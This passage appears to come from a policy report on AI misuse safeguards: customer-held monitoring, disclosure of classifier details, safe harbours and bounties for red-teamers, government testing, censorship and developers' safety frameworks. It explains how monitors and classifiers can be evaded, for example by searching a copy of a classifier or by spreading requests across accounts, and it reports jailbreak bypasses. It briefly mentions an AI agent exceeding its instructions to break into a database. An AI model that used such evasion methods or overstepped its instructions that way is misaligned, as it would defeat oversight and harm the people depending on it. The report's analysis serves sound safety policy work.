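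| Who pays for storage | The provider | The customer | The customer, presumably, when it stores the content |

In Anthropic's system, the ordinary classifiers still check each request as it arrives. The prompts and answers then go to the customer's storage, where Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. If it finds a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team retrieves the case and looks up the conversations in its own records. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs this process instead of Anthropic.

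OpenAI's system is similar, except that OpenAI also gets a limited signal and can act on it. A customer that disagrees can appeal and choose to share the relevant conversations as evidence.

The two companies' rules are closer than the dispute in August suggested. OpenAI's documentation allows it to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer, with written notice. In one version, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps encrypted content on its own systems and excludes it from human review unless the law requires it. In another, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep and read flagged content if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can therefore require retention for an individual customer, as Anthropic did for all its customers in June.

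Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but the customer pays for data storage, data transfer and staff to do the reviews. The staff probably cost far more than the rest. Suppose a bank sends a million requests a day, each about 20,000 tokens, or roughly 80 kilobytes, including the answer. Thirty days of traffic comes to 2.4 terabytes, which costs about $48 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte, though repeated reading and transfers could multiply that. If one request in 10,000 leads to a case and each case takes 15 minutes, the bank needs 25 hours of review a day, which costs $45,000 a month at $60 an hour.

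Customers can lose features as well. Anthropic says its new options don't change the model's behaviour, prices or rate limits. But according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a customer with the new form of zero data retention can't submit batches of requests for later processing or run agents on Anthropic's managed service. If it uses its own encryption key, it also can't make Fable's answers follow a fixed data format, which many programs rely on. A company whose software depends on these features may have to rewrite parts of it.

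### Where the new designs could fail

A customer that reviews its own alerts might be reviewing its own misconduct. This hardly matters when credentials are stolen or an AI agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into an internal database, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. The customer also knows things that Anthropic doesn't, such as whether it authorised a penetration test. But if the customer's managers approved the misuse, or the culprit works on the team that receives the alerts, an alert may only warn them to be more careful.

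Eligibility rules reduce this danger, since a front company for a weapons programme would probably find it harder than a large bank to qualify for the arrangement. The risk is greater with software companies that build products on Claude, because the person misusing the model may be an employee of one of their customers, several steps away from anyone who can investigate. OpenAI's design has an advantage here because it doesn't rely on customers to report themselves.

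Encryption with customer-held keys stops someone who steals the stored files from reading them, and it can keep the provider's employees out. But the monitoring software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, so the customer still has to trust that the provider's software does only what the provider promised, including after updates.

Technology can reduce how much customers need to trust a developer. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for tools such as confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor handles the data, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running there. These would give customers stronger evidence than a written policy. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including software updates, incidents and appeals. Updates are a particular problem for misuse monitoring,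 because developers often have to retrain a classifier within weeks, and each new version needs checking again.

Customer control also creates a risk that someone with enough access to the storage account will delete records or withdraw the key. The developer could treat a gap in the records as a warning sign and suspend the customer's account, but it would have to distinguish a cover-up from an ordinary configuration mistake.

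The alerts that reach OpenAI may contain too little information to act on. Suppose it receives 60 alerts labelled "cyber, high severity", of which ten concern real attacks. Suspending all 60 customers would cut off 50 innocent ones, but waiting for them to explain would give the attackers more time. A customer's refusal to share its conversations is weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent law firm might also refuse to protect client confidentiality. More detailed alerts would help, but they would reveal more about what the customer was doing.

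Separate storage also makes it harder to connect attacks on different customers. An attacker with stolen keys from three companies, each on a different cloud, could send ten requests through each company's account. These requests would have been hard to connect even under the June rule, because the data on Amazon's and Google's platforms stayed with those companies. Splitting monitoring between customers could make this even harder, unless the monitoring systems exchange signals about the accounts they flag.

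The privacy terms also slow Anthropic's learning. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the monitored content to train models or classifiers. When the system misses an attack or repeatedly flags honest work, Anthropic may therefore find out only if the customer tells it.

### Consumers have fewer choices

This changed little for ordinary users. Anthropic says the June rule did not affect its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans because it already retained those conversations. Standard retention also applied to business users of the Claude chat app before the rule. The dispute concerned organisations that had negotiated zero data retention, mostly for their own software or for programming tools.

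OpenAI similarly treats consumer and business users differently. Axios reports that its zero-retention controls don't apply to Free, Plus, Go and Pro users of ChatGPT. An OpenAI privacy policy allows the company to monitor any content that users submit or exchange on its platforms to prevent misuse. Even for businesses that use its API, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and a customer needs approval to have its content left out of them.

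There are reasons to treat the two groups differently. A bank has a security team that can review alerts and a contract that makes it responsible for its staff, while a consumer account may belong to anyone. If consumers held the only copy of their logs, an attacker with a consumer account could ignore the alerts. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and money, and a bank's trade secrets are not obviously more private. Consumers get weaker terms partly because they can't be relied on to review their own alerts, and partly because no single consumer can threaten to cancel a large contract.

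An employee whose company adopts Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may not gain any privacy, because flagged conversations are read by a colleague instead of a stranger at Anthropic, which some employees would find worse. Employers may also already hold long records, since Anthropic's Compliance API, a service for retrieving an organisation's data, stores transcripts from apps that run on employees' machines, such as Claude Code, for six years by default.

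### Human review and Clio

Human reviewers reduce wrong accusations, but they have to read private conversations to do it. If reviewers opened 600 accounts that each had a 16% chance of belonging to an attacker, they would find about 100 attackers and read the conversations of about 500 innocent people. Reviewing only accounts with a chance above 90% would keep most innocent people's conversations private but give attackers more time. A developer can reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers a summary first and opening the full text only if the summary still looks suspicious.

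Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. The system discards groups that are too small, because a description of two or three people's conversations might reveal who they are. Analysts see the remaining groups and their descriptions instead of individual conversations.

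Monitoring across conversations can reveal coordinated misuse. Anthropic reported that Clio helped it find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. Anthropic lists discovering new kinds of misuse as one layer of its safeguards, and Clio suits this task because analysts don't have to know in advance what to look for.

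Clio is much less suited to catching a lone attacker, because the minimum group size that protects an unusual patient's privacy also hides one person with an unusual weapons project. When analysts find a suspicious group, Anthropic has to identify the accounts in it before it can ban anyone, so the people in that group lose their anonymity. Clio usefully reduces how much of users' conversations people read, but software still processes every conversation and the developer collects as much data as before.

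### Telling the police, keeping records and deleting them

US law allows a developer that discovers a serious threat to tell the authorities in some cases, according to *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts access to users' communications but has exceptions, including consent and protection of the provider's own property. A provider may also disclose communications if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. It must hand over data when the police use the proper legal process. But de Mello Barreto found no clear general duty to report dangerous misuse of AI.

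The emergency exception applies more clearly to a user who describes a shooting planned for tomorrow than to one who comes under suspicion gradually. A 16% chance that someone is preparing a cyberattack, based on thirty questions over a month, would be hard to call an immediate danger to life. Reporting everyone at that level of suspicion would also mean reporting mostly innocent people to the police.

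Images of child sexual abuse are an exception to these discretionary rules, because US providers must report the apparent cases they find to a national clearing house. OpenAI therefore keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention, so zero retention already had limits before the dispute over Fable. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and support for police investigators.

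Anthropic's documentation says that even under zero data retention, it may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years. Yet Pogorelec reports that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has moved to the customer's storage. Customers concerned about this difference may want their contracts to specify which rule applies to flagged content.

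Other laws push towards deletion. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it for a stated purpose. Preventing misuse can be such a purpose, but a company should be able to explain why it needs 30 days rather than ten. By contrast, Anthropic's arrangement for health data under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and doesn't require immediate deletion. So only some regulated customers face a legal obstacle to retention, while others are bound by promises they made to their own clients.

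When the developer can't read the content, it also has little to give the police. It may know that an account triggered a severe alert, but the customer holds the evidence. Investigators can still demand that evidence from the customer, although a guilty customer then learns about the investigation.

### Should governments require monitoring?

The argument for government involvement is that a company can ban a user only from its own service. De Mello Barreto points out that someone banned by one developer can move to another, or use several models from the start so that no developer sees the whole project. A central body that collected reports could warn other developers. California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it.

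Legally, it is easier to require companies to report only what they happen to find than to require them to search. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, and American courts have upheld the reporting law for child abuse images because it leaves companies free not to search. But that freedom also weakens such a law, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to find less, for example by adopting encryption that prevents it from reading conversations.

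A stronger law could require companies to keep records, as the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 does for banks. The Supreme Court upheld that act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records and the rules covered particular kinds of transactions. De Mello Barreto doubts that the precedent transfers neatly to AI, because a conversation can expose intimate thoughts in a way that a bank transfer usually doesn't. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court gave stronger protection to phone location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. It also considered how comprehensive the records were and whether people could avoid creating them. That last factor gives AI users the weakest argument for protection, because they choose what to type, but the argument will grow stronger as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

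If a law orders companies to search, judges may treat those searches as the government's own, and the Fourth Amendment then applies. Evidence that a company could have handed over voluntarily might become harder to use in court.

De Mello Barreto suggests limits that could make a mandate acceptable. Automated systems would look only for specified catastrophic dangers. Companies would not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk and would delete records after a fixed time. The police could not use the data for lesser offences, and people whose data was misused could sue. Such a law might improve privacy, since companies now decide how far to cooperate with officials and may hand over too much.

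These limits would work well against a single, plainly dangerous request. They are harder to apply to the thirty-request example, in which no request would be flagged by itself. To find that attacker, a company would have to keep everyone's unflagged conversations for some time, which is close to the blanket record-keeping that de Mello Barreto thinks may be unconstitutional. A law could instead require companies to store only scores or short summaries, but they would miss some of the attacks that justify the law.

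A mandate would also encourage people to leave monitored services. De Mello Barreto warned in 2025 that companies might move towards models that run on users' own devices. An attacker with enough hardware can already run Kimi K3.1 Pro that way, with no provider that a government could order to keep records. A monitoring law would still catch attackers who lack the money or skill to do that, but everyone who stayed on monitored services would lose privacy.

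## What developers disclose and who may test the safeguards

Most of what outsiders know about classifiers, vetting and monitoring comes from the companies that run them. A customer can see that Fable blocked a question, but not how many attackers got an answer. Outsiders would need inside information to check that, and some of that information would also help people defeat the safeguards.

Anthropic gave government testers documents on the design of its classifiers and let them watch the classifiers' scores. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this helped the testers find weaknesses faster, including more sophisticated ones. The same documents would presumably help an attacker just as much.

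### Sorting the information

The conflict is much sharper for some facts about a safeguard than for others.

| Information | What outsiders can do with it | What attackers gain | Sensible audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | Work out why an answer was poor or missing | Little, since they usually notice blocks anyway | Everyone |
| Its scope | Plan their work, and object if it covers too much | A rough idea of what is unguarded | Everyone, in broad terms |
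| Error rates | Judge whether the safeguard is worth its cost | An estimate of how many attempts they need | Everyone, if the figures are averages |
| Test results | See who tried to defeat it, for how long and with what success | A sense of whether trying is worthwhile; a working method if the results describe one | Everyone for results, testers for methods |
| Exact rules, thresholds and scores | Check specific claims | Feedback for improving an attack | Vetted testers |

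A classifier's false-positive rate measures how often it flags harmless requests, so it is almost useless to an attacker. The miss rate, the share of harmful requests the classifier fails to flag, is a little more useful because it suggests how many attempts an attack might take. But the attacker still wouldn't know which request to send, and monitoring may catch the attempts before one succeeds. Publishing the miss rate usually seems worthwhile, since the public needs it to judge whether the safeguard is good enough. A breakdown by pathogen would be riskier to publish because it could show an attacker where the classifier is weakest.

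### Why a classifier is not a cipher

An old rule in computer security, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Banks rely on published encryption methods, so many experts can look for mistakes, and a bank that loses a key can replace it.

Part of this rule also applies to AI. A safeguard that worked only because its design was secret would be a poor one, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published the general designs of their classifiers and probes.

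The comparison fails because a classifier has no equivalent of a cipher's key. Someone who knows how a good cipher works but lacks the key has to try an astronomical number of possibilities. A classifier always gives some harmful requests a low score, and anyone with a copy could search for them without the developer knowing. Suppose the search takes 10,000 attempts, nearly all of which the classifier flags, and the developer bans an account after 20 flags. An attacker would need about 500 accounts to search on the live service, but none with a copy of the classifier. Keeping the classifier's weights and thresholds private forces attackers to use the live service, where the developer can monitor them.

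This secrecy becomes less effective over time, because attackers learn something from every block. A developer can replace the classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts the time to make a new one at 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two for evaluation and sometimes days for release. But a new classifier trained on mostly the same data probably keeps many of the old one's weaknesses.

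### What Anthropic publishes and withholds

That 2025 document is a redacted version of Anthropic's internal case that its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were good enough. It is fairly detailed, reporting that the classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised biology requests and every request from an internal trial about planning an attack. They blocked only 72.3% of the questions in a public virology test, but Anthropic had not aimed for 100% because public tests leave out the most dangerous questions.

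Anthropic also predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is a modest target, since it allows between 36 and 73 such days a year, but outsiders can check whether the company meets it by following the forums where people post jailbreaks.

Anthropic said it redacted details that were proprietary or could help attackers, and analyses that were preliminary. It did not publish its full threat models, which describe how an attack might unfold. This is a significant gap, because much of the argument depends on the assumption that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and readers cannot see most of the evidence for it. Anthropic also withheld its account of how the safeguards work when another company hosts the model. It cited confidentiality, a reason that may have more to do with business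 than with safety.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards help show what users lose by giving fallback rates on several tests and comparing Fable's scores with those of Mythos. The company has disclosed less about how often its safeguards miss dangerous content. In August 2026 it said that its loosened biology classifier would "generally" trigger on such content, which is vaguer than the percentages it had published 15 months earlier. Disclosures can also be hard to find. Fable's launch announcement, for example, left out the model's hidden limits.

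Some of the numbers developers leave out would be of no use to an attacker. When Anthropic replaced its cyber classifier in June, it said how often the new one blocked the reported bypass, but not how many more harmless requests it flagged. Security is not a convincing reason to withhold that number. There may be an innocent reason, since counting harmless requests requires someone to decide which of the flagged ones were harmless.

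### The biological risk judgement on Mythos 5.1

Before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model could not, though it already assumed that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Such judgements help determine how strict safeguards have to be.

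Outside reviewers who had only the published evidence agreed that the conclusion was probably right, but questioned how strongly that evidence supported it. Most of it came from experts who worked with the model and judged its advice. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each of those three had a one-in-three chance of seeing a dangerous ability, all three would miss it about 30% of the time.

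The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences. The model had a million tokens, a graphics processor and two hours of tool use, while the human participants had two to three hours. A million tokens cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices, while a specialist's time would cost several hundred dollars. The reviewers estimated that the humans received two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard tasks with a larger budget, so the test may have understated what Mythos can do. Anthropic could have settled this by showing how the score changed with the budget.

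The reviewers' main concern was that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the evidence on chemical and biological risks. For some other risks, such as the model acting autonomously, it had given outsiders a near-final version to examine.

Almost nothing the reviewers wanted to know would help anyone build a weapon, including the number of experts, the test budgets and whether there was an outside check. The experts' questions might, but an outside assessor could read those in confidence and publish only a verdict, as financial auditors do with company accounts. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports. Without such a check, the reviewers' agreement is only moderately reassuring, because Anthropic chose the evidence they saw.

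### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to make some disclosures. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to test whether their measures work. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't specify how much outside testing developers must arrange, and it doesn't require them to disclose classifiers' error rates.

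Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The permitted grounds don't include "preliminary analysis", one of the reasons Anthropic gave in 2025, but a developer could probably stretch "trade secrets" to cover almost any detail of a classifier. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so the stored originals could become evidence if a published summary turned out to be wrong.

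Two definitions limit what the public will learn about misuse safeguards. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Hacking in which a person directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the law, although it is a large part of what Fable's cyber classifiers are meant to stop. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a universal jailbreak that has not yet led to harm would not normally qualify as one. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though from 2027 the public will get a yearly summary without names.

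Regulators get much more information under the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report before putting one of the most advanced models on the market. The report describes every safety measure and its limitations, compares the risks with and without safeguards, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can also ask for more detail on the safeguards.

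The public gets a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Developers can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The European approach suits exact rules and thresholds, because a regulator can examine them without publishing them. It works only if the regulator has enough people who understand the disclosures. The experts who led the drafting of this chapter urged the EU to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Neither set of rules guarantees that the public will see average error rates, which would be useful and safe to publish.

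### Safe harbour for independent researchers

Outsiders can also learn about safeguards by testing them, but the leading companies' terms of service have often prohibited the necessary tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed the company's disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, which may prevent them from doing other work even if nobody sues.

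Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues also report that some researchers study milder problems than they would like, share serious findings only with close contacts, or believe that knowing someone at OpenAI helps them get into its access programme. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from the proposal. Better evidence would be hard to collect, because research that people decided not to do leaves no record. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a policy memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), also argues that companies implicitly threaten to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

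Companies have reason to be wary of a general promise never to suspend researchers. A tester and an attacker may send exactly the same requests, so attackers would exploit it. Under the 2024 proposal, trusted universities or nonprofits could decide who counts as a researcher, or companies could explain suspensions and hear appeals. Letting outside institutions decide would also stop a company from favouring its friends, though researchers without institutional backing might still struggle to get access.

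The EU code adopted part of the idea in 2025. Developers who sign it promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately creating a significant risk to the public. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, though longer delays are allowed in exceptional cases, such as when the findings would materially increase the risk. These protections seem to cover only evaluators whom the developer has accepted, so a researcher whose application fails would gain little.

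The code also calls for outside evaluation before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers are exempt if a comparable model has already proved safe or if they can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other firms, published an industry version, a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service and to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim. The protection covers only systems the company owns or controls. The announcement contains no explicit promise about account suspensions, so the safe harbour is closer to the legal half of the 2024 proposal than to the technical half.

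HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research is meant to fill a gap in government policy. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Getting a model to give a harmful answer may not involve breaking into anything. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but a company can use the platform without adopting the safe harbour.

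### Bounties and their terms

Companies that run bug bounties let participants attack their safeguards and pay those who succeed. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. In return, companies usually want some control over when a finding becomes public.

Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability without notice from the company, according to its general disclosure policy as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The company also says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. A delay makes sense while a flaw remains unfixed, but the quoted terms set no deadline like the EU's 30 business days, so researchers can't be sure how long they might have to wait.

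OpenAI relies partly on a network of red-teamers whom it selects from applicants. It decides which members to call on and what they test, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. The network brings in expertise that the company lacks, but its members depend on the company for their next assignment, which makes it harder for them to criticise it.

Training on findings from paid testers has helped safeguards stop more attacks, but it has also made them block more harmless questions. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and used the older half to generate new training examples for a classifier. On the newer half, the share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought more harmless biology examples in the training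 data would probably fix this.

Companies could tell the public more about jailbreaks if they had a shared scale for how serious each one is. Anthropic has been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others since June 2026. The scale covers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A company could publish the score on the day it confirms a jailbreak and keep the method private until it has a fix.

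### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have had far better access than anyone else described here. Anthropic gave them early versions of its classifiers and several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully guarded. They also saw lists of known weaknesses and detailed content rules, including specific forbidden requests.

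| Tester | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | Answers and blocks, through an ordinary account | Anything, at the risk of losing the account |
| Bounty hunters | Mostly the same, sometimes with feedback on how well an attack worked | Findings, after coordinating the timing with the company |
| Evaluators under the EU code | The most capable version on the market and the one with the fewest safeguards, with the model's written reasoning where available | Findings, normally after a delay of no more than 30 business days |
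| CAISI and the UK institute | Unprotected models, design documents, detailed rules and live classifier scores | Some results, under agreements with each company |

This access led to the largest changes. The government testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. Anthropic also improved its classifiers in response to other findings. An outsider with an ordinary account might have found some of the same problems, but would have had to guess where to look.

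The public learns much less. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. After Amazon researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gave no figures. The UK institute had needed only a few hours to get past Fable 5's safeguards on single questions. The two findings are compatible if other companies' safeguards fail even faster, but readers cannot tell from Anthropic's statement whether they do.

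The testing is also voluntary. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to the safeguards of its most advanced models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks, but a company that disliked the results could stop cooperating. Independent researchers are therefore still useful, despite their poor access. For example, the unsigned exam-question test of Fable found over-blocking in particular subjects that was not visible in Anthropic's average for all sessions.

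### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods used to block dangerous material work just as well for blocking legitimate speech. Their paper won an award at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), according to *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a notice from their university, LMU Munich.

According to this argument, safeguards against misuse can also be used for political censorship, because the techniques work regardless of the values they serve. A developer that can filter virology out of the training data can also filter out accounts of a massacre. Refusal training can teach a model to avoid criticizing a ruling party, and a classifier can block an answer about a president as easily as one about a pathogen.

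China's 2023 rules already require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the country's internet regulator makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Private owners can also impose their preferences on a model's answers. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from his company's chatbot Grok, and its tone changed soon afterwards, apparently because of new hidden instructions.

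Censors don't need AI safety research. A government can ban foreign models altogether, as China has done, and keyword filters are much older than language models. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge this and don't want alignment research to stop. Still, better safeguards could make censorship cheaper and harder to notice. Fable's users knew about its biology block partly because it stopped a question about giraffes. A political filter accurate enough to leave every harmless question alone would annoy few people, and many users might never find out that it existed.

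Disclosure would help more with political and historical restrictions than with weapons safeguards, because it conflicts little with security. A list of the historical events that a model refuses to discuss would endanger nobody, unlike a list of the exact biology requests that a classifier blocks, which could guide an attacker. Developers could therefore publish their political and historical restrictions in full, and one that refused could not plausibly cite public safety.

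The EU code asks developers to tell the AI Office which topics their models should refuse, but this is a useful check only while the regulator can be trusted. A government that orders censorship won't demand an honest list. Some suppression is also unplanned, and developers can't disclose restrictions they don't know about. Western models have been more reluctant to discuss some subjects in Simplified Chinese, probably because much of the text available for training comes from censored websites.

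For these cases, Ball and Hackemann want standard tests that cover many countries and kinds of information and that outsiders can run without the company's help. The questions could be public, and a researcher could ask them from an ordinary account. Refusals would be easier to detect than slanted answers, since people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Researchers would also need to be able to publish embarrassing results without losing their accounts, a protection the 2024 safe harbour proposal was meant to provide.

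## How developers weigh costs against risk

Outsiders see only part of the evidence, so developers mostly decide for themselves how strict their safeguards should be. The largest developers have written down in advance how they will decide, in documents called safety frameworks. These name capabilities that would make a model dangerous and describe the safeguards the developer plans to have once a model reaches them.

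### What the frameworks require

Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 against the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, which cover harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

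| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Significant help with known weapons; replacing rare experts for new ones | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or making a threat without human help | Critical Capability Levels |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | Critical Capability Levels |
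| What the developer must do | Keep classifiers, vetting, red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Make a safety case before general release |
| May a competitor's conduct count? | Yes, with extra disclosure and approval | Yes, under conditions | Google acknowledges that its security measures work fully only if others adopt them |
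| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | A corporate governance body |

Fable's cyber classifiers caused much of the over-blocking, but Anthropic's policy did not set how strict they had to be, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks.

The frameworks also treat cost differently. Anthropic has to explain in regular risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but doesn't formally weigh that risk against the benefits. It can still consider cost when deciding what counts as sufficient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence, tries to recommend the least disruptive measures that work, but the company's leadership can overrule the group or decide without it.

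### The promise to pause

Anthropic's framework used to be stricter. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

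Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to doing the latter on its own.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, governments had been slow to act, and some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. It admitted that this had not yet happened.

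The remaining commitments to delay apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic will hold back such a model if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its close competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

Anthropic's freedom to hold back a risky model is worth much less than a promise to do so. The new policy no longer binds the company when a less careful rival is about to overtake it, which is when a company is most tempted to release such a model. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thought it better to say so openly than to break the promise quietly later. The immediate effect on misuse safeguards was small,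 because Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

### Marginal risk and competitors

Marginal risk is the harm a developer's model adds to what people could already do, and how the developer measures it determines whether a competitor's model should count. For biology, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic used the tools available in 2023. Against a fixed baseline, the measured risk rises as models improve. If a developer instead compares its model with whatever its rivals offer today, the added risk can be close to zero even when the total risk is large.

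Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success without advanced AI, and a 5% chance if the attacker can use either of two equally good models. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not reduce the risk, because attackers would use the other one. Yet together the models raise the chance of success by four percentage points, and neither developer takes responsibility for that increase.

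OpenAI's framework is meant to limit this kind of reasoning. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it rigorously confirms that this has happened, publicly announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Two developers who both follow this rule can't drive each other to weaker safeguards, since neither may become less protective than the other. But one careless developer could lead both to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because attackers would already be using the careless developer's model.

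Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If it thinks the industry's total risk is high and defends a release partly by pointing to competitors, it has to publish how its models and protections compare with theirs. If the comparison plays a major role in that defense, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the release.

### From red-teamers' effort to harm prevented

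A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant.

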